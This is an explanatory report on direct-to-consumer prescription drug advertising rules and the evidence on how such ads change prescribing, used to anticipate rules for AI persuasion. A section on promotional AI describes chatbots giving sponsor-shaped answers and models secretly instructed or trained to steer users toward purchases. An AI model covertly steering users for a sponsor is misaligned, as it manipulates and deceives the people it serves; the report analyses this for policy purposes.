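# What permissive and restrictive drug advertising rules predict about rules for AI persuasion

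## What are the two kinds of drug advertising regime, and why compare them with AI?

Direct-to-consumer advertising (DTCA) is the promotion of prescription drugs to the public rather than to doctors. Americans see a great deal of it, mostly on television. Drug companies spent over $10 billion on it in 2024, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. The United States and New Zealand are the only countries that explicitly allow DTCA. Their regimes are permissive, meaning that the law allows branded prescription drug advertising to the public, subject to conditions on content. Other industrialised countries have restrictive regimes, which forbid such advertising, though Canada's ban has a large loophole. French television, for example, carries no DTCA because European Union law forbids it.

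The split has lasted about four decades, long enough for researchers to study what happens when companies are allowed or forbidden to promote products directly to the public that most buyers cannot judge. Lawmakers now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). People ask AI chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, what to buy and what to take for a headache, and sellers have an interest in the answers.

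Both sides of the debate over drug advertising have a serious case. Companies maintain that the public wants information about medicines. Senator Pat Roberts, a sponsor of a 2007 US law on drug advertisements, cited research that the advertisements lead people to see a doctor, ask thoughtful questions and raise sensitive subjects. The law professor Todd Zywicki makes a free-speech argument in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (2026), saying that patients lose access to information when the state silences a lawful industry. *Strategies for patient empowerment through the promotion of medicines in Israel* (Schwartzberg, Barnett-Itzhaki and colleagues, 2017) attributes Israel's ban to the view that medicines are not ordinary consumer goods, and that misleading promotion can lead to misuse and put pressure on doctors to prescribe particular drugs. Both sides can be right,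 because the same campaign could prompt one person to see a doctor in time and lead another to take a drug that does them no good.

### Who decides, and whom companies try to reach

*Basics of Drug Ads*, a public guide from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that oversees prescription drug advertising, defines a prescription-only drug as one that patients cannot use safely without medical supervision. To get such a drug, a patient needs a prescription from a licensed practitioner, usually a doctor. The doctor is therefore a gatekeeper, meaning a professional whose approval the patient needs before obtaining the advertised product.

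Patients still make several decisions themselves. FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) lists whether to make an appointment, ask about a particular drug, fill the prescription, start taking the drug and keep taking it. An advertisement can influence any of these decisions, before or after the visit to the doctor, but it cannot by itself get the patient the drug.

Drug companies use three types of advertisement to address the public. A branded advertisement names a drug and makes claims about what it does. A reminder advertisement names a drug but makes no claim about what it does. FDA applies this to pictures as well as words, so a reminder for an asthma drug may not show a pair of lungs. A disease-awareness advertisement, which FDA calls "help-seeking", describes a condition and urges people to seek care without naming a drug, though it may name the sponsoring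 company.

Drug companies spend most of their US promotional money on things other than direct-to-consumer advertising (DTCA). One of these is detailing, which is promotion to doctors by company sales representatives, including visits and free samples. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* (Leonardo Alves, Lexchin and Mintzes, 2018) collects estimates of total US promotional spending that range from $57.5 billion in 2004 to $27.7 billion in 2010. The gap is probably due partly to different methods, but both figures are far higher than the roughly $4.2 billion spent on DTCA in 2005. By the higher estimate, companies spent an average of $61,000 per doctor in 2004. They also pay respected physicians, known in the trade as key opinion leaders, to speak to other doctors about their products.

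An advertisement can raise a company's sales by taking them from a rival product, called business stealing, or by adding sales across the whole product class, rivals and generics included, called market expansion. Much of the drug research tries to tell the two apart. If a campaign only moves patients from one cholesterol drug to a near-identical one, the health gain is close to nil. The health effect of market expansion is harder to judge, because the new patients may include people who needed treatment and people who did not.

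### The United States

US law allows companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public, but it has regulated the content of prescription drug advertisements since 1962, when Congress added section 502(n) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section requires each advertisement to include a true statement "in brief summary" of the drug's side effects, effectiveness and contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take it). In print, the summary takes up a lot of small type because FDA's regulations require it to include every risk in the drug's approved labelling.

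The other basic requirement is fair balance. Under the regulation, which OMB.report's *Prescription-drug advertisements* reproduces, an advertisement is not a "true statement" if it lacks a fair balance between information on side effects and on effectiveness. Lawyers at King & Spalding, in the US chapter of Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026), say that in practice an advertisement must present risks and benefits in comparable depth and detail, and readers must be able to find and read the risks about as easily as the benefits. The advertisement must also keep to uses consistent with the approved labelling. FDA does not require companies to submit DTCA for clearance before it runs, and in 1996 it published a notice to correct some speakers at a 1995 public hearing who had believed otherwise.

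Companies first tried DTCA in the early 1980s, and FDA confirmed in 1985 that the existing regulations applied to it. Those regulations called for a full list of risks, which fits in a magazine advertisement but not in a television commercial of ordinary length. They therefore let broadcast advertisements give only the drug's most important risks, in a "major statement", if the company also made "adequate provision" for the audience to obtain the full labelling.

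The adequate provision rule existed before 1997, but accounts on both sides of the argument often suggest that FDA created it that year. In September 2025 FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), declared that the agency had "established a loophole" in 1997. Zywicki, who opposes the department's plan to close it, also writes as though FDA introduced adequate provision that year. In its *Draft Guidance for Industry; Consumer-Directed Broadcast Advertisements; Availability* (1997), FDA described adequate provision as part of the regulations then in force, and acknowledged that it had never told companies how to satisfy it. Under the draft, a company could meet the requirement by directing viewers to several sources of the full labelling: a toll-free telephone number, a current print advertisement, a website and a doctor or other health professional. FDA issued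 the final version in August 1999. According to FDA's *Consumer-Directed Broadcast Advertisements Guidance*, a set of questions and answers, it did not differ substantially from the draft.

The 1997 guidance created no new right and bound nobody, FDA included, but it let companies buy airtime with a fair idea of what the regulator would accept. Spending rose from $985 million in 1996 to more than $4.2 billion in 2005, which *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements* attributes to the guidance. But spending was already rising before 1997, so the guidance may not explain the whole increase. FDA itself noted in 1997 that direct-to-consumer advertising had become increasingly popular during the 1990s. *Twelve Years' Experience with Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs in Canada* (Mintzes, Morgan and Wright, 2009)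 compiles inflation-adjusted figures in which US spending more than doubled between 1995 and 1996, though the size of that jump is uncertain because the figures for the two years come from different publications.

Reminder advertisements are legal in the United States, and they don't have to include risk information because they make no claims. FDA doesn't allow them for drugs with a boxed warning, its strongest label warning of serious harm. Disease-awareness advertisements that don't imply a particular drug fall outside FDA's rules, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, oversees them.

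Congress returned to television in 2007, when it required that the major statement in broadcast advertisements be "clear, conspicuous, and neutral". FDA proposed standards in 2010 and made them final in November 2023, with a compliance date of November 20, 2024. There are five:

- The major statement must use consumer-friendly language that people can readily understand.
- Its audio must be at least as easy to understand as the rest of the advertisement, in volume, articulation and pacing.
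- On television, the spoken risks must also appear as text at the same time, for long enough to read easily.
- The format of that text must make it easy to read.
- Nothing seen or heard during the major statement may be likely to interfere with comprehension of it.

While drafting these standards, FDA ran an experiment that varied whether on-screen text repeated the key words of the spoken risks, how positive the pictures were, and whether the pictures agreed with the spoken risks. Matching text improved viewers' understanding. The experiment did not support the idea that positive or inconsistent pictures reduced understanding, but FDA kept the standard on interference, relying on other research about distraction. The rule changes how companies present the main risks but not the content of those risks. Adequate provision also remains in force for now, although *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein,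 2026) reports that FDA has scheduled a proposal for December 2026 to remove it.

A complete US ban would take an act of Congress and raise difficult questions of free speech, according to Schwartzberg and colleagues. The Supreme Court has recognised since 1976 that the First Amendment protects commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a transaction. Government may regulate commercial speech more than political speech, but its power to do so is limited. FDA therefore defended its 2023 rule by arguing that it advanced two substantial public interests, ensuring that advertisements leave a truthful overall impression and that patients know more when they make decisions about their care.

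### New Zealand

New Zealand has a permissive regime because its Medicines Act 1981 does not ban advertising prescription medicines to the public. Schwartzberg and colleagues attribute this to accident, since nobody was advertising prescription medicines in 1981 and the question did not come up. Medsafe, the regulator, states in its *Guideline on the Regulation of Therapeutic Products in New Zealand* (2023) that companies may lawfully advertise any approved medicine to the public, apart from most controlled drugs.

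A branded advertisement there must carry the words "Prescription Medicine" or similar, the name and quantity of each active ingredient, the medicine's purpose, and the advertiser's name and address. On risk, the law requires only that the company state that the medicine has risks and benefits and tell people where to find out more. The company does not have to name the main risks, as US broadcast advertisements must. The Act is stricter about persuasive technique. It bans testimonials, any suggestion that a health professional uses or recommends the product, and any claim that the product cannot cause harm. An advertisement that does not mention a therapeutic purpose, such as a reminder advertisement, needs only the advertiser's name and address.

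Industry codes cover some of what the Act leaves unregulated. The code of Medicines New Zealand, the drug companies' association, bars companies from comparing prescription medicines in advertisements to the public and requires them to state whether the public health system funds the drug. The law does not require compliance, but Pharmac, the state body that decides which medicines to subsidise, commonly requires it in supply contracts, even for companies outside the association, according to the New Zealand chapter of Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026*. Most suppliers also follow the code of the Advertising Standards Authority, a self-regulatory body whose adverse decisions attract publicity and the attention of Medsafe.

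Companies can also have the Association of New Zealand Advertisers check an advertisement before it runs. Medsafe (2011) described this service to firms as the Therapeutic Advertising Pre-vetting System. Companies commonly use it, but *The Legal 500 Pharmaceutical Advertising Chapter 2022* (Tompkins Wake, 2022) notes that the law does not require it. Nor does the law require a regulator's approval before publication. Parliament has since repealed a replacement for the 1981 Act before it took effect, and lawyers expect the next attempt to keep DTCA lawful.

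### The European Union and Canada

Directive 2001/83/EC requires EU member states to ban advertising prescription-only medicines to the general public, and a separate broadcasting directive repeats the ban for television. Companies may still promote these medicines to doctors and run disease-awareness advertisements. British rules, which date from the country's EU membership, bar any advertisement likely to lead members of the public to use a prescription-only medicine. In its handbook, the Blue Guide, the regulator still encourages disease-awareness campaigns, provided the sponsor leaves out brand names and does not narrow the range of treatments described.

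Canada has a partial ban. Its Food and Drugs Act prohibits DTCA, but a 1975 amendment to the regulations let advertisers tell the public a drug's name, price and quantity so that people could compare pharmacy prices. In 1996, a health ministry policy paper redrew the boundary between advertising and "information dissemination", and companies took it as tacit approval for disease-awareness advertisements. In November 2000, the ministry decided that reminder advertisements were allowed under the price provision, although Mintzes and colleagues note that they rarely if ever mention a price. No other country with a ban makes this exception.

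Spending on branded advertising in Canada rose from under C$2 million a year before 1999 to more than C$22 million by 2006. Unlike the United States, Canada did not exclude drugs with serious warnings. The drug advertised most on television in 2006 was Celebrex, an arthritis medicine with a US boxed warning and three Canadian safety advisories. Canadians also see American advertisements directly. US channels made up about 30% of English-speaking Canadians' viewing in this period, so Canada's restrictions never covered all the drug advertising they saw.

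| | Branded advertisement | Reminder advertisement | Disease-awareness advertisement | Detailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful, with fair balance and main risks | Lawful, except for drugs with a boxed warning | Lawful | Lawful |
| New Zealand | Lawful, with a general statement on risks and benefits | Lawful, with advertiser's name and address | Lawful | Lawful |
| European Union | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful if it names no drug | Lawful |
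| Canada | Unlawful | Lawful since a 2000 policy paper | Lawful since a 1996 policy paper | Lawful |

The right-hand columns hardly vary. A restrictive regime closes only one or two channels, so promotion or the audience's attention may move to another, which is called displacement. Legislatures played a surprisingly small part in opening the channels. In New Zealand the statute did not address the question, and in the United States and Canada a regulator explained how it would interpret an existing rule.

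### Three kinds of promotional AI

When HHS announced stricter oversight of drug promotion in September 2025, it included AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions. The comparison in this report is wider and covers all promotional AI output, meaning AI-generated text or recommendations shaped by a commercial sponsor's interest. At least three kinds of output fit this definition, and they differ in how much the user can see.

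The most familiar form of AI advertising is a labelled advertisement beside an answer. When someone asks a chatbot about hay fever, for example, it writes its reply without regard to any sponsor, and a box marked "Sponsored" appears next to the reply. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and Google's AI products now carry advertisements. The closest equivalent in drug advertising is the television commercial, which interrupts the programme without changing it.

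When an AI system's answer includes sponsored content, the payment changes the answer. The system might name one antihistamine first, describe it more warmly, or leave out a cheaper equivalent. This is more like a key opinion leader, a doctor paid to speak to other doctors, than a commercial, because the message is persuasive when the audience takes its source to be independent. Leonardo Alves and colleagues cite an internal calculation by Merck, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, which estimated that discussion groups led by a paid doctor returned 3.66 times the investment, against 1.96 times for a meeting with a sales representative. That is a company's own estimate for a single drug, but it fits the reason firms give for using such speakers, which is that doctors are sceptical of messages that come openly from the manufacturer.

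A model instructed or trained to persuade goes further than one that gives sponsored answers, because promotion becomes the purpose of the conversation. A business can use text hidden from the user to instruct a model to steer people towards a product. Or a developer can train the model on many examples so that it becomes more likely to give replies that lead to a sale. This resembles detailing, in which a sales representative works one to one, answers objections and follows a script. US court cases have revealed company instructions that staff should not mention specific evidence of harm. The boundary with sponsored content is not sharp, since a business could instruct a model simply to mention a brand once, which would fit better with sponsored answers.

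The kinds also differ in how well disclosure fits them. Disclosure is a required statement, such as a risk warning or a "Sponsored" label, meant to let the audience give promotion less weight. A label is easy to attach to a box, but it is much less clear where to put one when the influence consists of an omission or the order in which a reply lists its options.

### What the drug evidence can predict

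A finding from drug advertising research transfers to AI only if the mechanism that produced it is also present with AI. A drug advertisement usually works through a gatekeeper. The viewer sees the commercial and asks a doctor about the drug, and the doctor agrees or refuses. The same steps apply if a chatbot promotes a prescription drug. If it promotes shoes or a loan, nobody stands between the recommendation and the purchase, so a measured effect of DTCA on prescriptions is a poor guide to the size of the effect on sales.

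Displacement requires a company that still wants to sell and another lawful channel for doing so, but it doesn't require doctors. Where both conditions hold for AI, the experience with drug advertising is informative even if the product isn't a drug. Risk warnings work when people notice them, understand them and give them weight, which has to be checked separately for a spoken list on television and a small label beside a chatbot's reply.

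A finding about drug advertising also has to be sound before anyone applies it to AI. Only two countries have permissive regimes, and they differ from countries with restrictive regimes in many ways besides advertising. In New Zealand, for example, Pharmac influences which drugs patients take, regardless of what they have seen on television. Simple comparisons between countries are therefore weak evidence about advertising. Studies deserve more weight if they follow a rule change within one country or compare people who saw different amounts of advertising under the same rule.

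Even when the mechanism is present, we can usually predict only the direction of an effect, not its size, because an AI system can reach people at a different cost and adapt to each of them. When the mechanism is missing, the drug evidence leaves the question open, and experiments on AI itself are needed to settle it.

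## How much does drug advertising change what doctors prescribe?

Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood (2023) point out in *Prescription Drug Advertising and Drug Utilization* that Americans' spending on prescription drugs rose sharply as US spending on direct-to-consumer advertising climbed. We cannot infer from these two trends alone how much advertising added to prescribing, because companies choose which drugs to advertise, where and when, with sales in mind.

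### Why simple correlations mislead

Companies tend to advertise most where people already favour their products. Some may base each month's advertising budget on the previous month's sales, so that sales drive advertising. A company may also launch a television campaign while its representatives are visiting doctors most often, and a simple comparison would then attribute prescriptions that resulted from the visits to television. These habits all make advertising look more effective than it is. Advertising looks less effective than it is when a company advertises because a new competitor has arrived, or because doctors rarely diagnose the disease its drug treats, since heavy advertising then coincides with weak sales.

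Competition between advertisers also makes the effect of advertising harder to measure. Sinkinson and Starc (2017) give an example in *Ask Your Doctor?*, a study of the market for statins, which lower cholesterol. Suppose demand for Pfizer's statin, Lipitor, rises in one city. Pfizer advertises more there, and AstraZeneca responds with more advertising for its own statin, Crestor. A researcher who sees Crestor's advertising and Lipitor's sales rise together will wrongly conclude that advertising Crestor increases Lipitor's sales.

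Economists usually report the effect of advertising as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. If the elasticity is 0.1, 10% more advertising raises sales by about 1%. In the statin study, a simple regression gave an elasticity of 0.024 for a company's own advertising, and an equivalent regression that corrected for companies' choices gave 0.147. The simple regression underestimated the effect by more than four fifths.

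For antidepressants, the simple method erred in the other direction, overstating the effect of commercials. In *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, Shapiro (2018) first ignored lasting differences between places and changes over time. Commercials then seemed mainly to take sales from rival brands, and their effect hardly faded from one month to the next. After Shapiro corrected for these differences and changes, the effect on the choice of brand was less than half as large, and 90% of it was gone within two months. Researchers can't fix the problem with a standard discount, because the direction of the error varies. They need differences in advertising that weren't caused by differences in demand.

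### Finding advertising that demand did not cause

Sinkinson and Starc found such differences in the 2008 US election. American television is divided into about 210 local markets, and everyone in a market receives the same local stations. Candidates concentrate their money on competitive markets. In October 2008, presidential commercials ran 8,073 times in Cleveland and never in New York. Stations must give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime, and campaigns often buy premium slots that push out already booked commercials. In the median market, during the month with the most political advertising, campaigns displaced about nine Lipitor commercials, or 16% of the total. In the market at the 90th percentile, they displaced 18, or 30%.

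The researchers matched monthly counts of commercials to prescriptions in 186 markets from July 2007 to November 2008. The prescriptions were for people insured through large employers, and the researchers repeated the analysis on a 10% sample of people in Medicare's drug plans. Television commercials were running for four cholesterol drugs at the time: Lipitor, Crestor, Vytorin and Zetia.

Political commercials displaced all four, so they alone could not separate the effect of a company's own advertising from that of its rivals' advertising. Pfizer's withdrawal of a Lipitor campaign in April 2008 made this possible. The campaign featured Robert Jarvik, who developed an artificial heart but was not a licensed cardiologist, and many critics, including members of Congress, considered it misleading. Pfizer ran no Lipitor commercials until September, so a burst of political advertising during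 the pause reduced Crestor's commercials but not Lipitor's.

The design assumes that the election affected sales of cholesterol drugs only by displacing drug commercials, and that the effect of the Lipitor pause did not vary between markets in a way related to demand. Several checks support the design. When the researchers pretended that the primaries had taken place in 2009, the drop in sales around primary dates disappeared. Companies did not make up for the lost commercials in neighbouring months or in local radio or newspapers. Payments to doctors did not follow the election calendar, although the data for that check come from 2014.

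Sinkinson and Starc's preferred estimates imply that 10% more advertising would raise a brand's revenue by about 1.4%, and that the same increase by its rivals would lower it by about 1.2% (elasticities of 0.1395 and −0.1155). The standard errors imply wide 95% ranges for these elasticities, from about 0.03 to 0.25 for own advertising and from about −0.23 to zero for rival advertising. In the Medicare sample, the own-advertising elasticity was almost the same, at 0.131.

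One of Sinkinson and Starc's supporting comparisons is weaker than it looks. Lipitor's sales were about 9.5% lower in months when a market had local political advertising, except during the pause in Lipitor's commercials, when that loss vanished. They see this as a sign that Crestor's commercials had been taking patients from Lipitor. But the loss would have vanished even if Crestor's commercials had taken no patients, because there were no Lipitor commercials for political ads to displace. The evidence that rivals take sales from each other therefore rests on the regressions that use the amount of advertising for each drug.

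Shapiro instead compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of television market borders. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, assigns each county to a market, and cable and satellite companies carry that market's stations there. In Ohio, five counties in the Cleveland market touch counties in the Columbus market. People on the two sides live in similar places, well away from both cities, but they see different commercials. If Pfizer buys more airtime in Cleveland than in Columbus for its antidepressant Zoloft, comparing prescriptions across the border should show the effect of the extra advertising.

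Shapiro made this comparison along 153 borders, using monthly prescribing data from 1997 to 2003 for a random 5% of the doctors who prescribe antidepressants, and advertising data for the 101 largest television markets. Permanent differences between the two sides of a border don't affect the result, because the method measures only how prescribing on the two sides diverges when advertising does. A cold winter or a factory closure might increase both depression and advertising, but it would affect neighbouring counties alike.

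The method assumes that prescriptions on the two sides would have moved in parallel if advertising had not differed. That assumption could fail if sales representatives also visited doctors more often, a practice called detailing, wherever more commercials ran. Shapiro checked records of visits to 2,134 general practitioners and 167 psychiatrists and found that visits did not rise where television advertising rose. This is because drug companies' consumer divisions buy the commercials, while their sales divisions run the visits and schedule them mostly by how much each doctor prescribes. Shapiro also tested commercials for over-the-counter sleep aids, which should have had little to do with antidepressant prescriptions, and found no meaningful effect.

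The border estimates show that a company's commercials help its rivals. When Zoloft advertised 10% more, its own prescriptions rose 0.27% in the short run, and those of Paxil and Prozac rose 0.13% each. An extra dollar of Zoloft advertising per 100 residents in January 2002 led to about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions that month, about 20,000 of them for Zoloft. Strictly, these results apply to people who live near the borders, but Shapiro found similar effects at borders close to cities and at more remote ones.

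Alpert and colleagues used a change in Medicare, the US federal health programme for people aged 65 and over. On January 1, 2006, Medicare began to cover outpatient prescription drugs through a new benefit called Part D. Older people could now afford more drugs, so advertising to them became more profitable. Companies increased their advertising most in markets with many older residents. The share of people over 65 ranged from 8% in Houston to 26% in Fort Myers-Naples, Florida. A 50-year-old in Fort Myers saw the additional commercials but did not get the new insurance.

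The researchers therefore studied people aged 40 to 60, using pharmacy claims from more than 40 large employers between 2004 and 2010. They looked at drugs for depression, diabetes, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and osteoporosis. They measured advertising by Nielsen ratings, which track how many people watched a commercial, rather than by company spending. Before 2006, these adults saw almost the same amount of drug advertising in older and younger markets, and their prescriptions followed the same trend. After 2006, exposure to commercials for these drugs rose by an additional 8.1% in older markets, and prescriptions rose by an additional 4.5%. The researchers calculated an elasticity of 0.54, meaning that a 1% rise in exposure increased prescriptions by about 0.54%. About 71 views of a commercial led to one more prescription.

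This design depends on a more demanding assumption than the other two, because Part D must have affected younger people's prescriptions only through advertising. Alpert and colleagues tested three other routes:

- **Prices:** Prices paid by younger patients did not fall more in older markets.
- **Detailing:** The researchers had no local records of visits to doctors, so they tested it indirectly. Sales representatives can concentrate on older neighbourhoods within a television market, but a commercial reaches the whole market. Prescriptions did not rise more in the older neighbourhoods of the same market.
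- **Doctors' habits:** Doctors who wrote more prescriptions for older patients might have done the same for younger ones. If so, prescriptions should also have risen in drug classes that nobody advertised. They rose there by 1.3%, compared with 8.2% in advertised classes. An alternative measure gave a less comfortable comparison, 2.3% against 6.2%.

If the entire rise in the unadvertised classes came from something other than advertising, the elasticity falls to between 0.34 and 0.45. The researchers acknowledge that detailing remains the weakest point.

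### Who gains when a company advertises more

The effect of one company's campaign depends on what its competitors do. An earlier version of the statin study, Sinkinson and Starc's *Ask Your Doctor?* (2015), found that a company's revenue rose by 0.76% when it ran 10% more commercials and fell by 0.55% when its rivals ran 10% more.

Suppose two companies each sell $1 billion worth of statins a year and spend $50 million on television advertising. A 10% increase in advertising costs $5 million. If only one company advertises more, its revenue rises by $7.6 million and its rival's falls by $5.5 million. If both do, each company's revenue rises by only $2.1 million, because it gains $7.6 million from its own commercials and loses $5.5 million to its rival's. The table shows what one company gains or loses after paying for the extra advertising, ignoring the small cost of making the pills.

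| | Rival keeps advertising steady | Rival advertises 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps advertising steady | $0 | −$5.5 million |
| Company advertises 10% more | +$2.6 million | −$2.9 million |

Each company is better off advertising more, whatever its rival does, but if both do, each ends up $2.9 million worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these elasticities, it arises whenever the additional advertising costs each company between $2.1 million and $7.6 million. Below that range, both profit from advertising more, and above it, neither has a reason to.

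In the 2015 version, 10% more advertising across the class raised revenue from non-advertised drugs by 0.2%. A third company that sold $1 billion worth of statins and never advertised would therefore gain $2 million in revenue, almost as much as each advertiser gains from spending an additional $5 million.

These elasticities changed between versions of the paper. Alpert and colleagues give the range in the published article, Sinkinson and Starc's *Ask Your Doctor?* (2019), as 0.0761 to 0.1395 for a company's own advertising. The 2015 estimate is at the bottom of that range. The top is the estimate that Sinkinson and Starc preferred in 2017, which allows each drug's sales to shift separately before, during and after the Lipitor pause. With the 2017 figures, a company that advertises 10% more on its own gains $14 million in revenue and its rival loses $11.6 million. If both advertise more,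 each gains $2.4 million. The gain and loss when only one company advertises more are nearly double the 2015 figures, but the gain when both do hardly changes. The figure for non-advertised drugs is also stable, at 0.19%. The published abstract reports the same pattern of losses for advertised rivals and gains for drugs that nobody advertises.

The $5.5 million that moves from one company to the other in the example is business stealing. Econofact's *Could Drug Ads Have Positive Side Effects?* (2018), a summary for general readers, notes that in the extreme case of perfect substitutes, the companies might be better off if they all agreed not to advertise. The $2 million that goes to the third company is market expansion, mostly from people who were not taking a statin before.

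When advertising mainly takes customers from rivals, companies buy more of it than they would jointly want, because each ignores its rivals' losses. They buy less than they would jointly want when it mainly expands the market, because much of the benefit goes to others. Shapiro found signs of the second pattern among antidepressants. When rivals spent an additional dollar per 100 residents in a market, a company cut its own advertising there by about three cents. Shapiro then simulated a cooperative that set advertising for the whole industry, as American orange juice and milk producers do. It would advertise four times as much as competing companies, and 18% more people would take antidepressants. Shapiro treats this as an upper limit, because the simulation assumes that companies take full advantage of each other's spending.

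Switching between drugs may explain why commercials help rival antidepressants but hurt rival statins. Depression often takes several attempts to treat, and a patient who can't tolerate one drug's side effects may switch to another, so a commercial that brings someone into treatment can end up benefiting a different brand. Shapiro estimates that 90% of the effect on the whole class fades in about six months, compared with two months for the effect on the choice of brand. Statin patients seldom switch. The difference may also come partly from method, since the statin estimate for rivals has a wide margin of error that includes zero.

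### What the doctor does with the request

This kind of market expansion needs a gatekeeper. A commercial can send a patient to a doctor, but the doctor may prefer another drug, and the patient's insurance may cover only a cheaper one. Viewers may also remember the condition and forget the brand, because most of a typical antidepressant commercial is about the illness, how the drug works and its side effects. Iizuka and Jin's *The Effect of Prescription Drug Advertising on Doctor Visits* found that higher advertising spending was associated with more doctor visits, especially after the FDA clarified its rules in August 1997. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Should the Government Restrict Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising?*, written by a member of the Medicare research team, reports that the additional visits usually ended with a generic drug or a non-drug treatment, and argues for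 caution about new restrictions.

The Medicare study supports this account. After Part D began, younger people in markets with older populations filled more prescriptions for generics in the advertised classes, while brands that did not advertise saw little or no increase. Critics of DTCA, including the American Medical Association, worry that it drives patients from cheap generics to expensive brands. Some patients may have made that switch, but more switched to a generic or started on one. Prescriptions for the advertised brands also rose, so the finding only partly eases concerns about cost.

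Most of the growth came from people starting treatment. Among Medicare patients in the statin study, the elasticity was 0.371 for first prescriptions and 0.131 for all prescriptions. Alpert and colleagues attribute about 70% of the increase they found to new patients and the rest to existing patients who took their drugs more regularly. By their rough calculation, about 63% of existing patients had enough of the drug to cover at least 80% of days, compared with only about 32% of those who started because of advertising. Some of the new patients may have had milder conditions or less need for treatment. Treating a chronic condition does little good if the patient soon stops, so a count of new prescriptions overstates the benefit.

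### How large the effect is across a whole class

A rule on advertising applies to every company, so the effect that matters for policy is what happens when they all advertise more. The three studies' estimates of this effect differ by a factor of about ten. Under Sinkinson and Starc's preferred estimates, gains and losses among the advertised brands nearly cancel, so 10% more advertising by all of them raises their revenue by about 0.24%. Alpert and colleagues put Shapiro's result for antidepressants at about 0.5%. Their own result is 5.4%, but for 10% more views rather than 10% more spending. Research on other consumer products has found that elasticities based on views are on average 2.3 times as large as those based on spending. Dividing by that ratio reduces their estimate to 2.3%, or to between 1.4% and 1.9% after allowing for the other effects of Part D.

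Alpert and colleagues compare their figure with Sinkinson and Starc's estimate for a single company's own advertising, which makes the gap look small. The 0.24% is a fairer comparison, because Part D led the advertisers in a class to increase their advertising at the same time. Alpert and colleagues suggest that the gap comes partly from the kind of change each study measured. An election removes some commercials for a few weeks, and people who already take a drug keep refilling their prescriptions. Part D brought a large and lasting increase in advertising. The researchers also think ratings capture exposure better than counts of commercials do. Either reason could be right, but some of the gap may be an effect of Part D that their checks missed.

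A later study, *Promoting Wellness or Waste?* (Shapiro 2022), is closer to the low end. It found that 10% more antidepressant advertising raised new prescriptions by 0.3%. The evidence that advertising brings more people into treatment is therefore much firmer than the evidence on how many, though any one change in advertising probably has a small effect.

This uncertainty matters when researchers estimate advertising's effect on total drug spending. Alpert and colleagues estimate that DTCA accounts for about 31% of the growth in US drug spending since 1997, but they advise caution about the figure. They measured the effect from an 8% difference in exposure and applied it to advertising spending that grew many times over. If each additional commercial has less effect than the one before, as all three research teams expect, the true share is lower. Using the estimates for statins or antidepressants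 would lower it further.

### What a ban would do to sales

Sinkinson and Starc simulated a ban on statin advertising starting in January 2008. In their model, each month a patient takes Lipitor, Crestor, another statin or none, and last month's choice strongly affects this month's. They estimated how advertising changes those choices, then set all advertising to zero and tracked the simulated market through the year.

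If commercials had been banned, about 636,500 fewer people would have started taking statins in 2008, or about 2% of all statin patients. Manufacturers would have lost 3.9 million patient-months of sales, with new patients accounting for 87% of the lost revenue. Crestor's sales would hardly have changed, because the harm from losing its own commercials would have roughly offset the benefit of Lipitor's ending. Lipitor's sales would have risen in the months when Crestor was advertising and Lipitor was not, and fallen slightly in the others. The paper's 2015 version used a simpler simulation, in which a ban cut the quantity of Lipitor sold by 2.6% and of Crestor by 1%.

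Most of the decline falls on statins that nobody advertised, many of them generics. The companies that advertise would lose little, and they would save the $135 million that statin advertising cost in 2008. Makers of cheaper drugs would lose more, as would any patients who would have benefited from treatment. Restricting advertising would therefore not move patients towards generics, at least in this class.

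Sinkinson and Starc estimate that the missing patients would have avoided about 7,500 heart attacks. That figure combines their sales estimate with clinical results from other research, and it depends on the new patients benefiting about as much as ordinary ones. The lower adherence in the Medicare study is a reason to expect a somewhat smaller benefit. Statins are a favourable case, since they are effective, have few side effects and come in cheap versions. Banning advertising for a drug with more risks or a smaller benefit could improve health, even if it changed sales by the same amount.

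The simulation holds prices and detailing fixed. Sinkinson and Starc defend this for the short run, because insurers negotiate prices nationally and companies set their detailing plans a year ahead. Shapiro's data fit that view, since companies did not suddenly change their detailing when antidepressant commercials began in 1999. But a permanent ban would give companies a reason and the time to reorganise their sales forces, and they could spend the money saved on television on more visits to doctors. The simulated fall in sales is therefore an estimate for the first year, before companies respond.

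## Do drug advertisements inform patients or mislead them?

Sales data can't show whether drug advertisements inform or mislead patients, because an insurer's record of a prescription doesn't indicate whether the patient needed it. Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors to doctors to describe scripted illnesses, so the researchers knew what condition each actor was portraying.

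### What doctors do when a patient asks for a drug

The team recruited 152 family doctors and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. Between May 2003 and May 2004, trained actors made 298 unannounced visits to their offices, with nearly every doctor seeing two actors. One described major depression, which often goes untreated. The other described adjustment disorder with depressed mood, a low mood that follows a stressful event, for which the benefit of an antidepressant is less certain. In about a third of the visits, the actor mentioned an advertisement and asked for a brand-name drug. In another third, the actor asked whether medicine might help, and in the rest, the actor asked for nothing.

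| What the actor asked for | Major depression: given an antidepressant | Adjustment disorder: given an antidepressant | Major depression: given minimally acceptable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% | 56% |
| A brand-name drug | 53% | 55% | 90% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% | 98% |

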